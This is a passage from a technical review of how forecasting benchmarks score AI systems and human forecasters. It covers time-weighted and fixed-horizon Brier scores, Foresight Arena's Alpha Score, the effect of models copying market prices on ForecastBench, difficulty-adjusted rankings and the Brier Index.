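Take a question that has a 20% chance of resolving Yes on day 1 and otherwise resolves No on day 2. By day 2, everyone knows the answer and forecasts 0%. If the outcome is Yes, the day-1 forecast p is the forecaster's whole score. If the outcome is No, it is only half of the score, because the perfect forecast on day 2 makes up the other half. The expected score is

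0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8 × p²/2,

which is lowest at p = 33%. An honest forecaster who says 20% expects 0.144, while one who says 33% expects 0.133. Linear weights make it worse, because day 1 then counts for only a third of the total after a No, and the best report rises to 43%.

The distortion can be larger on longer questions. Suppose a question has a 20% chance of resolving Yes, spread evenly over ten days, and can resolve No only at the end. The best report on day 1 is 42% with equal weights and 71% with linear weights. Schuler and colleagues' proof that the time-weighted score is strictly proper doesn't rule this out, because their formula takes the question's length as given.

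Sempere and Lawsen had earlier found the same flaw in the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open used, and they described its effect as large. The flaw can distort a ranking even if nobody exploits it deliberately, because an AI system that expects events to happen sooner than they do would beat an honest and accurate one.

Metaculus solves the problem by fixing the weight of every day in advance. If a question resolves early, the days until its scheduled close still count, with a score of zero. In the two-day example, day 1 counts for half of the total whether or not the question resolves early, so the best report is the honest 20%. The days after resolution score zero for every forecast, so they don't affect the incentive.

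The drawback is that correct forecasts can earn surprisingly little. If a year-long question resolves Yes after 73 days, a forecaster who earned 80 points on each of those days averages only 16 over the full year. Metaculus's guide has an entry for people who wonder why they got a small score when they were right.

Goel and colleagues divide by the number of days a question was actually open, which would normally create the same incentive. But FutureSim's agents can see each question's resolution date from the start, so they know how much each day will count. The disadvantage is that agents also learn when to expect the decisive news, because Goel and colleagues set the resolution date to the earliest day on which the answer could be inferred.

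### Forecasters who prefer early rewards

Fixed weights are enough for forecasters who care only about the size of their score. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) points out that forecasters may also care when they receive it. If a question can resolve early to Yes but not to No, an impatient forecaster will value the reward for a correct Yes more highly, which has the same effect as giving Yes outcomes extra weight.

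They work this out for the Brier score. Suppose the total chance of a Yes is q, the chance of an early Yes is e, and an early reward is worth 1 + r times as much as a late one. The best report is then

(q + er) ÷ (1 + er).

In the two-day example, q and e are both 20%. The best report is 33% when r is 1 and 43% when r is 2. These match the earlier answers because averaging over open days counted the day-1 forecast twice as heavily after a Yes as after a No, and linear weights counted it three times as heavily. Ordinary impatience, such as an r of 5%, would have a much smaller effect, giving a best report of 20.8%.

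Hoga and Lehmann looked for the effect in Metaculus forecasts by comparing 775 questions that resolve on a scheduled date, such as those about elections, with 798 questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Events forecast at 25% happened 23.2% of the time on the scheduled questions but only 17.1% of the time on the others.

To rule out differences in who answered which questions, they then compared each of 202 active forecasters' own forecasts on scheduled and any-time questions, weighting the forecasts to balance the topics. The gap remained: for events that happen 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% on scheduled questions and 36.4% on any-time questions. For events that happen 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%. Removing the extra bias would have improved the Brier score on any-time questions by more than 3.5%.

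The overestimation is well supported, but impatience may not be the main cause. In Hoga and Lehmann's formula, impatience multiplies the odds of a Yes by at most 1 + r. To explain the gap at 70%, an early reward would have to be worth nearly 60% more than one at the deadline, even though half of the forecasts covered 118 days or less. At 30%, a 17% premium would be enough.

Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't separate impatience from a cognitive bias that affects the same kinds of events. They think a bias is unlikely, because the pattern reverses in a small set of questions that ask whether something will not happen. But a general tendency to expect too much change would produce the same reversal, because people who overestimate the chance of an invasion also underestimate the chance of no invasion.

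If human crowds overestimate the chance of events that can happen at any time, whatever the reason, a model can beat them on questions about such events by lowering every forecast a little, without knowing anything about the events. A benchmark could check for this by reporting scores separately for these questions and for questions about scheduled events.

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies and find drawbacks in all of them. Organisers could increase later rewards to offset impatience, but they would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. They could correct the forecasts afterwards, but they would need to know exactly how people distort them. They could also remove the rewards, but forecasters would then lose their reason to be careful. For most purposes, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and to withhold the reward until then.

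### Asking when instead of whether

Forecasters can also give probabilities for when an event will happen. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology does this for floods, with forecasts that look seven days ahead. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show how to score such forecasts when nobody knows what happens after the last day. For every time s up to the limit τ, the forecaster states the probability F(s) that the event will have happened by then. The score is

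∫₀^τ (F(s) − o(s))² ds,

where o(s) is 1 if the event has happened by time s and 0 otherwise. This amounts to adding up the Brier scores for a separate question about each moment. In the two-day example, the honest forecast is 20% by day 1 and 20% by day 2. Both days count equally whether or not the event happens on day 1, so there is no reason to exaggerate. The method also works for a forecast of the median date, but not for one of the average date. As Hoga and Lehmann show, organisers still have to wait until τ before rewarding anyone, or impatient forecasters will again favour early dates.

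Fixed weights don't remove the advantage of having more information, which Friday's rain forecaster had over Monday's. Taggart and colleagues simulated three forecasters who made the best possible use of what they knew about the lifetimes of 10,000 products. Their average errors on this kind of score still ranged from 0.50 for the best informed to 1.37 for the least informed.

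## Comparing each forecast with the market or crowd at the same moment

Organisers can remove the advantage of forecasting later by scoring everyone's forecast as it stood at one set time. Where that is impractical, they can compare each forecast with a market price or crowd forecast from the same moment.

### One moment for everyone

The simplest arrangement is a common deadline, such as ForecastBench's due date. Metaculus gets a similar effect on questions that stay open for weeks with spot scores, which by default count the forecast in place when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. Forecasting earlier or updating later doesn't change the score, and someone with no forecast in place at that moment has a coverage of zero.

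The Peer score can be calculated as a spot score. To calculate a forecaster's Peer score, Metaculus subtracts each other forecaster's logarithmic score on the question from the forecaster's own, averages the differences and multiplies by 100. Suppose three people have forecasts of 80%, 60% and 50% when the site reveals the crowd's forecast, and the event happens. Their logarithmic scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.69, so their spot Peer scores are 37.9, −5.3 and −32.6. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

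A Peer score depends on who else took part. Without the third forecaster, the second would have scored −28.8 instead of −5.3 with the same forecast. Peer scores from tournaments with different participants are therefore hard to compare. Beating the average participant is also a fairly low bar. The crowd's combined forecast normally has a positive Peer score, so a bot that copied it would have one too. A market price or a combined crowd forecast is a harder reference to beat.

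Forecasters with the same deadline can also stop collecting information at different times. A ForecastBench team that searches in the last hour of its 24-hour window can use news that came out after another team finished searching. This rarely matters for a question that resolves in six months, but it can for one that resolves the next day.

### Foresight Arena's sealed forecasts

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that combines a common deadline with a market price from the same moment. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions chosen from Polymarket's most heavily traded markets.

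Agents submit sealed forecasts so that they can't copy each other. Before the deadline, an agent publishes a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the code, but the agent can no longer change them. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the secret number, and a program on a blockchain checks that they produce the same code. The benchmark also stores each market's price at the deadline, which is the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers.

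An agent's Alpha Score on a question is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. With a market price b, an agent's forecast p and an outcome o, it is

α = (b − o)² − (p − o)².

If the market price implies a 60% chance, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A positive score means the agent did better than the market, and an agent that submits the market price gets zero. The agent can't influence the market's part of the formula, so the Alpha Score is still proper, unlike most skill scores that divide by the reference.

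Sealing doesn't stop agents from copying the market price, which is public until the deadline, or from waiting to forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's own language-model agent forecasts in the last ten minutes so that its information is almost as recent as the price it has to beat.

### How many predictions an edge takes to detect

An edge is a market's Brier score minus a forecaster's, averaged over questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who call this the Alpha Score, calculate how much it varies by chance. If the event's true probability is q, the variance on one question is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where b − p is the gap between the market price and the agent's forecast. An agent that stays close to the price therefore has a very stable score but can gain little.

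To have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of α, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluation needs about

n = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² ÷ α²

independent predictions. With events at 50% and an agent that differs from the market by 15 percentage points, an edge of 0.02 takes 348 predictions, or 50 rounds of seven questions. An edge of 0.01 takes 1,392, and one of 0.005 takes 5,567.

Even these figures are based on a market that is easy to beat. An agent that moves 15 points away from the price gains 0.02 on average only if the true probability is about 14 points away in the same direction. Prices in heavily traded markets are probably rarely that far off. If the price is off by five points and the agent forecasts the exact probability, its average gain is only 0.0025, and detecting that takes about 2,500 predictions. It would take even more if several questions were about the same election,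 because their outcomes are not independent.

The agent scores in *Foresight Arena* come from a simulation, although the introduction leads readers to expect results from a live evaluation. The model names attached to the scores, such as GPT-5.2, are placeholders. The simulation still illustrates how hard small edges are to detect. Three simulated agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities instead of the market price. After about 350 predictions each, their Alpha Scores were between 0.003 and 0.005, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

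### What an old reference price does

Suppose a market's price is 60% at noon. News then lifts it to 90%, and at 2 pm an agent forecasts 88%. The event happens.

| Reference | Market's Brier score | Agent's Brier score | Agent's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon price (60%) | 0.1600 | 0.0144 | +0.146 |
| 2 pm price (90%) | 0.0100 | 0.0144 | −0.004 |

The agent read the same news as the traders and made slightly worse forecasts from it. Comparing its forecasts with the noon price still gives it an apparent edge seven times the size that Foresight Arena aims to detect.

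This result isn't due to how the question happened to resolve. If 90% is the correct probability after the news, the agent's expected edge is +0.090 against the noon price and −0.0004 against the 2 pm price. If news of this size arrived between the reference price and the forecast on just one question in nine, the agent would have an average edge of 0.01 without any foresight.

Conversely, a reference price newer than the forecaster's information makes the forecaster look worse than they are. ForecastBench's market questions have this problem, as discussed below. Even a price taken at the right moment can be out of date if nobody has traded recently, which is one reason to prefer busy markets.

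### When subtracting the market's score changes a ranking

If everyone answers the same questions at the same moment, subtracting the market's score can't change the ranking. Let M be the market's average Brier score on those questions and B the average Brier score of a given forecaster. Then for forecasters 1 and 2,

edge₁ = M − B₁ and edge₂ = M − B₂,

so edge₁ − edge₂ = B₂ − B₁.

M cancels out, so forecaster 1 has the larger edge exactly when it has the lower Brier score, and by the same margin. The ranking would be the same even if M were a poor reference, such as a year-old price.

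*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) compared rankings by raw Brier score with rankings by edge over the market in 25 rounds of ForecastBench data, and the two were identical in every round. Subtracting the market's score does, however, show whether a model beat the market. In the July 2024 round, the best of 130 model set-ups was a version of GPT-4o with a Brier score of 0.100 (lower is better). The market price scored 0.069, so all 130 had a negative edge. Fourteen of the top 15 had the market price in their prompts.

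The ranking can change when forecasters answer different questions, or the same questions at different times, because each then has a different M. In the rain example, suppose the market always gives the correct probability.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Market's expected score at that moment | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, says 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Friday, checks the radar | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
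| Friday, still says 60% | 0.24 | 0.15 | −0.09 |

Only the Monday forecaster's gap disappears, as a fair correction requires, and nobody has to estimate how quickly questions get easier.

The method assumes that a given level of skill earns the same edge on every question, which isn't quite true. TimeSeek's models did best against the market when the price was near 50%, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found the same pattern in 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. The average entry's edge was 0.035 higher on questions with the least certain prices than on those with the most certain. For the 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013. When a price is at 98%, a forecaster has almost nothing to gain by disagreeing and a lot to lose. A forecaster who answers mostly near-even questions can therefore look better against the market without being more skilled.

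### Why trading profit is a poor substitute

Another way to measure an edge over the market is to let agents trade and see how much money they make. Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as the ideal test of a finished forecasting system. But profit also depends on how much an agent bets, when it buys and sells, and how much risk it takes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six models traded with real money for 57 days. The models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but about 1% on average on Polymarket.

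An inaccurate forecaster can even make money where an accurate one loses it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is much further from the truth than the market, with an expected Brier score of 0.33 against the market's 0.25, but still earns ten cents per contract on average by buying at the market price.

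In another of their examples, a race has three possible winners. The forecaster gives them probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%, the market gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly closer. If the forecaster sizes bets by the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for maximising long-run growth, they lose on average 28% of the money staked.

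Gu and colleagues work out exactly how score and profit are related. For a yes-or-no market, suppose the agent buys 2(p − b) contracts at price b, with a negative number meaning a bet on No. Its profit before trading costs is

2(p − b)(o − b) = [(b − o)² − (p − o)²] + (p − b)².

The part in square brackets is the Alpha Score, and the last term is the squared disagreement with the market. Because the squared disagreement is never negative, an agent that uses this betting rule and beats the market's average score is certain to make a profit before costs. An agent that scores worse than the market can also profit if the squared disagreement is larger than its shortfall. In the 50-cent example, the expected Alpha Score is −0.08 and the squared disagreement is 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.08.

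Gu and colleagues then applied several betting rules to 94,453 real forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt, comparing each forecast with the market price at the same moment. Five of the 18 scored better than the market by a statistically detectable margin. One version of GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than the market, but betting on its forecasts with the rule above would have earned 16.8%. Equal bets on every market would have earned about 4%, and bets sized by the Kelly criterion would have lost everything. Betting on the forecasts of the most accurate combination, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have earned 39% with the rule above and also lost everything with Kelly.

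These returns assume that the agent's own trades don't move the price. In a small live test on Kalshi, an agent using Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. Because the result depends so much on six trades, it provides little evidence about the agent's skill across 1,605 forecasts.

### Copying human forecasts

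Many benchmarks take their questions from forecasting platforms, where people have often been forecasting them for months or years. Paleka and colleagues point out that these human forecasts may be in a model's training data or search results. On Manifold, for example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their bets. A model that finds the market's page can repeat its probability, which makes the claim that the model "matches human forecasters" circular.

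The problem can also distort comparisons between models, since one may have seen more human forecasts than another with a similar training cutoff. Human forecasters can also look at the crowd, but Paleka and colleagues argue that they have an incentive to beat it. A benchmark that measures the edge over the crowd rewards models for beating it too, and the organisers can give all of them the market price.

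ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, gives some models the market price. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored higher than any other model on the market questions, including several newer ones. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the models had found a shortcut that reveals little about their abilities.

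A system with web access can look up market prices on its own. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* summarises a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. When explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the system's explanation is consistent with its having only matched the market.

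### The copier line on ForecastBench

Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get on ForecastBench's market questions by submitting the market price it was shown, unchanged. The benchmark draws up each question set ten days before forecasts are due and records that day's market price, the shown price. For scoring, it uses the market price on the due date. On 3,175 resolved questions with both prices, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767. Copying the shown price therefore gives an edge of −0.0076 against the due-date price.

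The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because systems on this leaderboard may have tools for looking up current information. That price is a fair reference for systems with such tools, but it is ten days too new for a model that sees only the prompt. The resulting handicap of 0.0076 is at least as large as any lead that the models tested by Gu and colleagues had over the market.

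ForecastBench publishes its scores as a Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100 after an adjustment for question difficulty. Epoch AI describes a score of 100 as perfect, 50 as an uninformed guess and 0 as the worst possible. Converting Brier scores to the index doesn't change the ranking, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

Dominus's figures for the market questions are from August 2026:

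| Forecasts | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the shown price (median) | 68.1 |
| Shown price, submitted unchanged | 70.93 |
| Due-date price, submitted unchanged | 72.26 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the highest-scoring AI system here | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from the same models answering the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price improved the result in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. The models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% without it. When they had the price, their adjustments made it less accurate on average, since they would have done better by submitting it unchanged.

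Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 score no better than the shown price and 239 score no better than the due-date price. The 35 entries that beat only the shown price may have done so through better forecasting or with a newer price.

Some of these differences could be luck, so Dominus tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. With so many tests, a few entries will appear to beat the market by chance, so Dominus used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were worse than the market price and none was better. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that entries were shown, but the calculation uses the due-date price. Some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price in their prompts.

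Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest to a demonstrable edge, with +0.022 and +0.017 respectively. Both results are statistically significant when tested on their own, without the correction. Dominus considers it fair to test them this way because others had singled them out before the analysis, in a dispute over whether AI has caught up with superforecasters. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it was already doing well on this leaderboard.

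The superforecasters' result also depends on only 57 resolved questions, where they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. Under Foresight Arena's assumptions, reliably detecting an edge of that size would take about 460 predictions.

### What resemblance to a price can prove

Dominus counted how often each entry's forecasts came within half a percentage point of a market price. Among the 30 highest-ranked entries, the highest share was 67%, for an anonymous entry called red-lizard. Red-lizard might have used the price it was shown, looked up a current one, or reached nearly the same number independently, so the matches don't prove copying. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the teams behind outside entries don't publish their prompts, and the experiment comparing forecasts made with and without the price covers only ForecastBench's own models.

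Close agreement is also less suspicious than it sounds, because half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. When an event almost certainly won't happen, two competent forecasters will often give probabilities within half a point of each other.

Human forecasters used the market prices too. All 90 market questions in the superforecasters' set came with a price, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Starting from the price is sensible for anyone who wants an accurate forecast. The copier line shows only the score they could have had by submitting the price unchanged. That score changes with the set of resolved questions, so 70.93 is valid only for that date, and only for a copier who answers a representative sample of those questions.

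### Information that the price lacks

A forecaster with a negative edge may still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. In the 50-cent example, the forecaster who said 90% had an expected edge of −0.08 but was right that the price was too low. Someone who saw many such forecasts could learn to forecast 60% instead of the market's 50% whenever this forecaster said 90%, which would improve the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24.

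Vaticinus Research measures this kind of contribution. It fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone and another that also uses the forecast, then calculates how much better the second model's average logarithmic score is. In the 50-cent example, the improvement would be 0.020.

Across the 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, language models added about 0.001 per forecast, after a correction for the slight improvement that even a useless extra variable produces. That is about as valuable as learning that an event priced at 50% really has a 52% chance. Newer models added no more than older ones. In the one round with published human forecasts, 23 superforecasters added about 0.09, which is like learning that the 50% event has a 71% chance.

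The same analysis can distinguish models that add information from models that copy the market. When ForecastBench gave models the market price, their Brier scores typically improved by 0.033, almost entirely because their forecasts moved closer to the market. The information they added beyond the price stayed close to zero.

The measure is too noisy to rank individual models. When Vaticinus Research split the questions into random halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. The human figure comes from 56 questions, and part of it may reflect well-known biases in market prices that anyone could correct. Vaticinus Research also develops its own forecasting systems.

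The result for models may not apply to better-equipped systems, since ForecastBench mostly gives its own models basic prompts. Systems entered by outside teams, many of which do their own research, added 0.004 on average, although this advantage almost disappears without their best round. The five winners in Gu and colleagues' data are stronger evidence that some models' forecasts now contain information missing from the price, because each forecast was compared with the price at the same moment.

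## Adjusting for difficulty when forecasters answer different questions

Subtracting the market's score works only for questions that have a market. Half of ForecastBench's questions have none, because the benchmark generates them from data series such as share prices, temperatures and counts of protests. The difficulty of these questions has to be estimated from how well other forecasters did.

Differences in difficulty can affect scores far more than differences in skill. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran 12 forecasting set-ups on 400 ForecastBench questions, five times each. The questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and the set-ups for less than 3%. For the seven language models in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), the questions accounted for 85% and the models for 0.5%. In Murphy's data, a typical question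 raises or lowers a score by about 19 points on a 100-point scale, and a typical set-up by about 4. Two equally good set-ups that each answered a separate random sample of 100 questions would typically score about 3 points apart.

Studies of human forecasters have used simple corrections for question difficulty. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) takes a forecaster's Brier score, subtracts the average score on that question and divides by the standard deviation. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead subtracts the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. This also adjusts for timing, since those forecasts are usually recent. But both corrections depend on who else answered. A question that attracts only experts has a low average error and looks easy, so a good forecaster earns little credit for it.

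### The two-way model

ForecastBench deals with this by estimating the forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together. Its model treats the score of forecaster i on question j as a sum,

score = μ + α_i + γ_j + ε_ij,

where μ is the overall average, α_i is the forecaster's effect, γ_j is the question's effect and ε_ij is whatever remains, such as luck. A negative α_i means a better-than-average forecaster. The forecaster effects must add up to zero, and so must the question effects. Otherwise one could add 0.01 to every forecaster's effect, subtract 0.01 from every question's, and fit the data equally well.

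In this example, three forecasters each answer some or all of three questions: an easy one (E), a standard one (S) and a hard one (H). A question's difficulty, μ + γ_j, is the model's expected score for an average forecaster.

| | E | S | H | Raw average | Average difficulty | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | | 0.15 | |
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
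| B | – | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The difficulty-adjusted Brier score is a forecaster's raw average, minus the average difficulty of the questions they answered, plus the average difficulty of all the questions. The last term is the same for everyone and just puts the result back on a familiar scale. Forecaster A's raw average is 0.07 better than forecaster B's, but B's questions were 0.10 harder on average. After the adjustment, B is better by 0.03.

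Murphy describes a simple way to fit the model. It first assumes that all forecasters are equally skilled, so each question's difficulty is its average score. That gives 0.065 for question E, which is too high because C, the weakest forecaster, is one of only two who answered it. Subtracting these averages puts B ahead of A by 0.0225. The method then estimates each forecaster's effect, removes it from their scores, and averages the questions again. This second round puts B ahead by 0.028, and further rounds bring the lead to 0.03. A correction that subtracts only the plain average on each question stops after the first round.

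### When nothing links the question sets

The model could compare A and B without C because both answered S. But the comparison would then rest on one question, and luck in forecasting S would affect the result in full. With C included, the model gives two-thirds of the weight to the direct comparison on S and one-third to an indirect comparison, which compares A with C on E and B with C on H.

Suppose that nobody answered S and that C didn't take part, leaving only A's score of 0.05 on E and B's score of 0.22 on H. The 0.17 gap could come entirely from H being harder, entirely from A being more skilled, or from any mix of the two. All of these explanations fit the scores perfectly. The fitting method would still return equal skill, because it starts there and makes no correction when the starting point already fits.

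If C answers both questions, the problem disappears. A is 0.03 better than C on E, and B is 0.06 better than C on H, which again puts B ahead of A by 0.03.

ForecastBench needs such links because its superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and have not forecast since. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of those questions, so it can be compared with the superforecasters only through models that came in between. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls the comparison "extrapolated, not head-to-head".

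A chain of comparisons is less certain than any single comparison in it. If four independent comparisons each have a standard error of 0.005, the chain's standard error is 0.01. For scale, GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.02 when Bastani and colleagues introduced the adjusted scores.

### ForecastBench's rules

ForecastBench has used difficulty-adjusted scores since it relaunched in 2025. Of its two main leaderboards, the tournament board accepts any system, including those that search the web, while the baseline board covers models without tools or market prices. Dominus read the code to find out where each board gets its difficulty estimates.

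| Board | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Brier score of the market price on the due date | Two-way model |
| Baseline | Two-way model | Two-way model |

On the tournament board, the market serves as C for the market questions. It has a price for each one, so forecasters with no questions in common can be compared through it. The developers use the market's error in full because they think a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it. They don't do this on the baseline board, whose models can't look up current prices, and they plan to retire that board.

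Estimated difficulties change as new forecasts arrive, while the market's error is final once a question resolves. Over five days in August 2026, all 2,987 market questions changed difficulty on the baseline board, and none did on the tournament board.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* proves that combining the two methods, by subtracting the market's error before fitting a two-way model, doesn't change the ranking. This is because the model's question effect absorbs anything that is the same for all forecasters.

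**Ageing models.** ForecastBench leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Dominus gives no reason for the rule, but it is probably there because old models get worse. Suppose a model's average error grows by 0.02 over a year because its knowledge is out of date. The two-way model gives the ageing model a single fixed effect, so the increase shows up as questions getting harder by 0.02. A new model that is as good as the old one used to be will then look 0.02 better.

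The rule limits this problem but can't eliminate it, because models also age during their first year. Any remaining bias favours recent models over the superforecasters of 2024, and it could build up along the chain. The bias is probably small, though. On the tournament board it affects only dataset questions, whose prompts include a recent value of the data series.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that the benchmark begins resolving a team's forecasts after 14 days but doesn't rank a new system until day 50. The developers chose this wait after studying how stable the rankings were. According to Dominus, correlations between rankings on market questions levelled off at 0.8 to 0.9, and after 50 days about 70% of the models in the top quarter kept their place there, so a top-quarter position on day 50 is still uncertain.

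A system's first ranking also rests only on questions that resolved within seven weeks. Only two of the eight horizons for dataset questions, 7 and 30 days, are short enough to count. This gives a new system no direct advantage, since the adjustment accounts for how easy those questions were. But these results don't show whether the system forecasts equally well a year ahead.

### The developers' simulation

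Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger tested the adjustment by simulation in *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for an absolute version of the Brier skill score, and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

Like subtracting the market's score, the adjustment can't change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions. Its lead over the raw Brier score, the difference between 0.64 and 0.91, therefore comes entirely from giving the simulated forecasters different questions, and the size of that lead depends on how different the developers chose to make them. The adjustment would help much less on a benchmark where most forecasters share most questions.

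However, some of the scenarios do test a weakness of the tournament board, because the developers picked questions on which the market's error was an unusually poor guide to how hard forecasters found them. A harder test would also have made difficulty affect some forecasters more than others, and given those forecasters systematically harder or easier questions. Dominus's short description doesn't mention such a scenario.

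### A check on real systems

Murphy's data allow a rough check outside the simulation. Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), answered questions from two ForecastBench rounds, each with 100 market questions. xAI's Grok 4.20 answered only the first round, and Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B answered only the second. BLF's lead on market questions, in Brier Index points, depends heavily on which questions are included.

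| | All questions each system answered | Shared questions only |
|---|---|---|
| BLF's lead over Grok 4.20 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| BLF's lead over Foresight-32B | 2.8 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for the market's error should hardly change the first column, because the market price had nearly the same index in both rounds (81.4 in the first and 81.6 in the second). Applying the formula to these figures gives leads of 4.2 and 2.9, still far from the results on shared questions. BLF scored 5.4 points higher in the second round than in the first, and the market's error does not reflect that increase.

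Murphy also publishes adjusted scores for these systems, which imply leads of 7.1 over Grok and 2.4 over Foresight. Both leads are further from the shared-question results than the unadjusted leads. The adjusted scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula, so they may contain an error.

With only 100 questions in a round, much of BLF's improvement could be luck. Comparing systems on shared questions partly cancels out this kind of luck, but adjusting for difficulty doesn't, so Murphy bases the main comparisons on shared questions. Systems with no questions in common, such as GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, can't be compared this way.

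### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported its adjusted scores as the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √adjusted score). The square root undoes the squaring in the Brier score, and subtracting from 1 makes higher numbers better. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the Forecasting Research Institute explains an index of about 71 as the score of someone who says 71% for everything that happens and 29% for everything that doesn't. The index differs from the share of questions the forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but has an index of 51. Wang and colleagues report their tests of forecasting agents on the same scale.

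The institute first claimed that the index was strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that this doesn't follow, and the institute published a correction on 5 March 2026. With a single question, the index is 100 minus the forecast's distance from the outcome in percentage points. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58, while a forecast of 100% has one of 70.

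The institute replies that the problem fades as the number of questions grows. The square root applies to the average over all questions, and that average depends less on chance when there are more of them. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving yes, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 72%. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so a model gains almost nothing by exaggerating. Many of those questions are related, which reduces their effective number, but probably not enough to matter.

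The reply depends on ForecastBench averaging the scores before taking the square root. If it took the square root of each question's score and then averaged, it would rank systems by absolute error, which always rewards extreme forecasts.

The same order of operations matters when combining market and dataset questions. Suppose one system has Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 on the two types, and another has 0.09 and 0.10. The second has the better average, 0.095 against 0.10. But converting each type first gives the first system indices of 80 and 60, which average 70, while the second averages only 69.2. ForecastBench's published numbers show that it averages first. In April 2026 the superforecasters had 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions, and their overall index was 70.9, not the midpoint of 72.1. The institute is therefore right that converting to the index doesn't change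 the ranking. (The overall results in Murphy's main comparison do average the two indices, so this guarantee doesn't extend to them.)

### How a fixed performance loses five points

Adding back the average difficulty of all questions can change a forecaster's score even when their forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' forecasts on market questions haven't changed since 2024, and neither has the market's error on those questions, so their Brier score is still 0.0173 better than the market's. But their published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty, which rose by 37% as more questions resolved.

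| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
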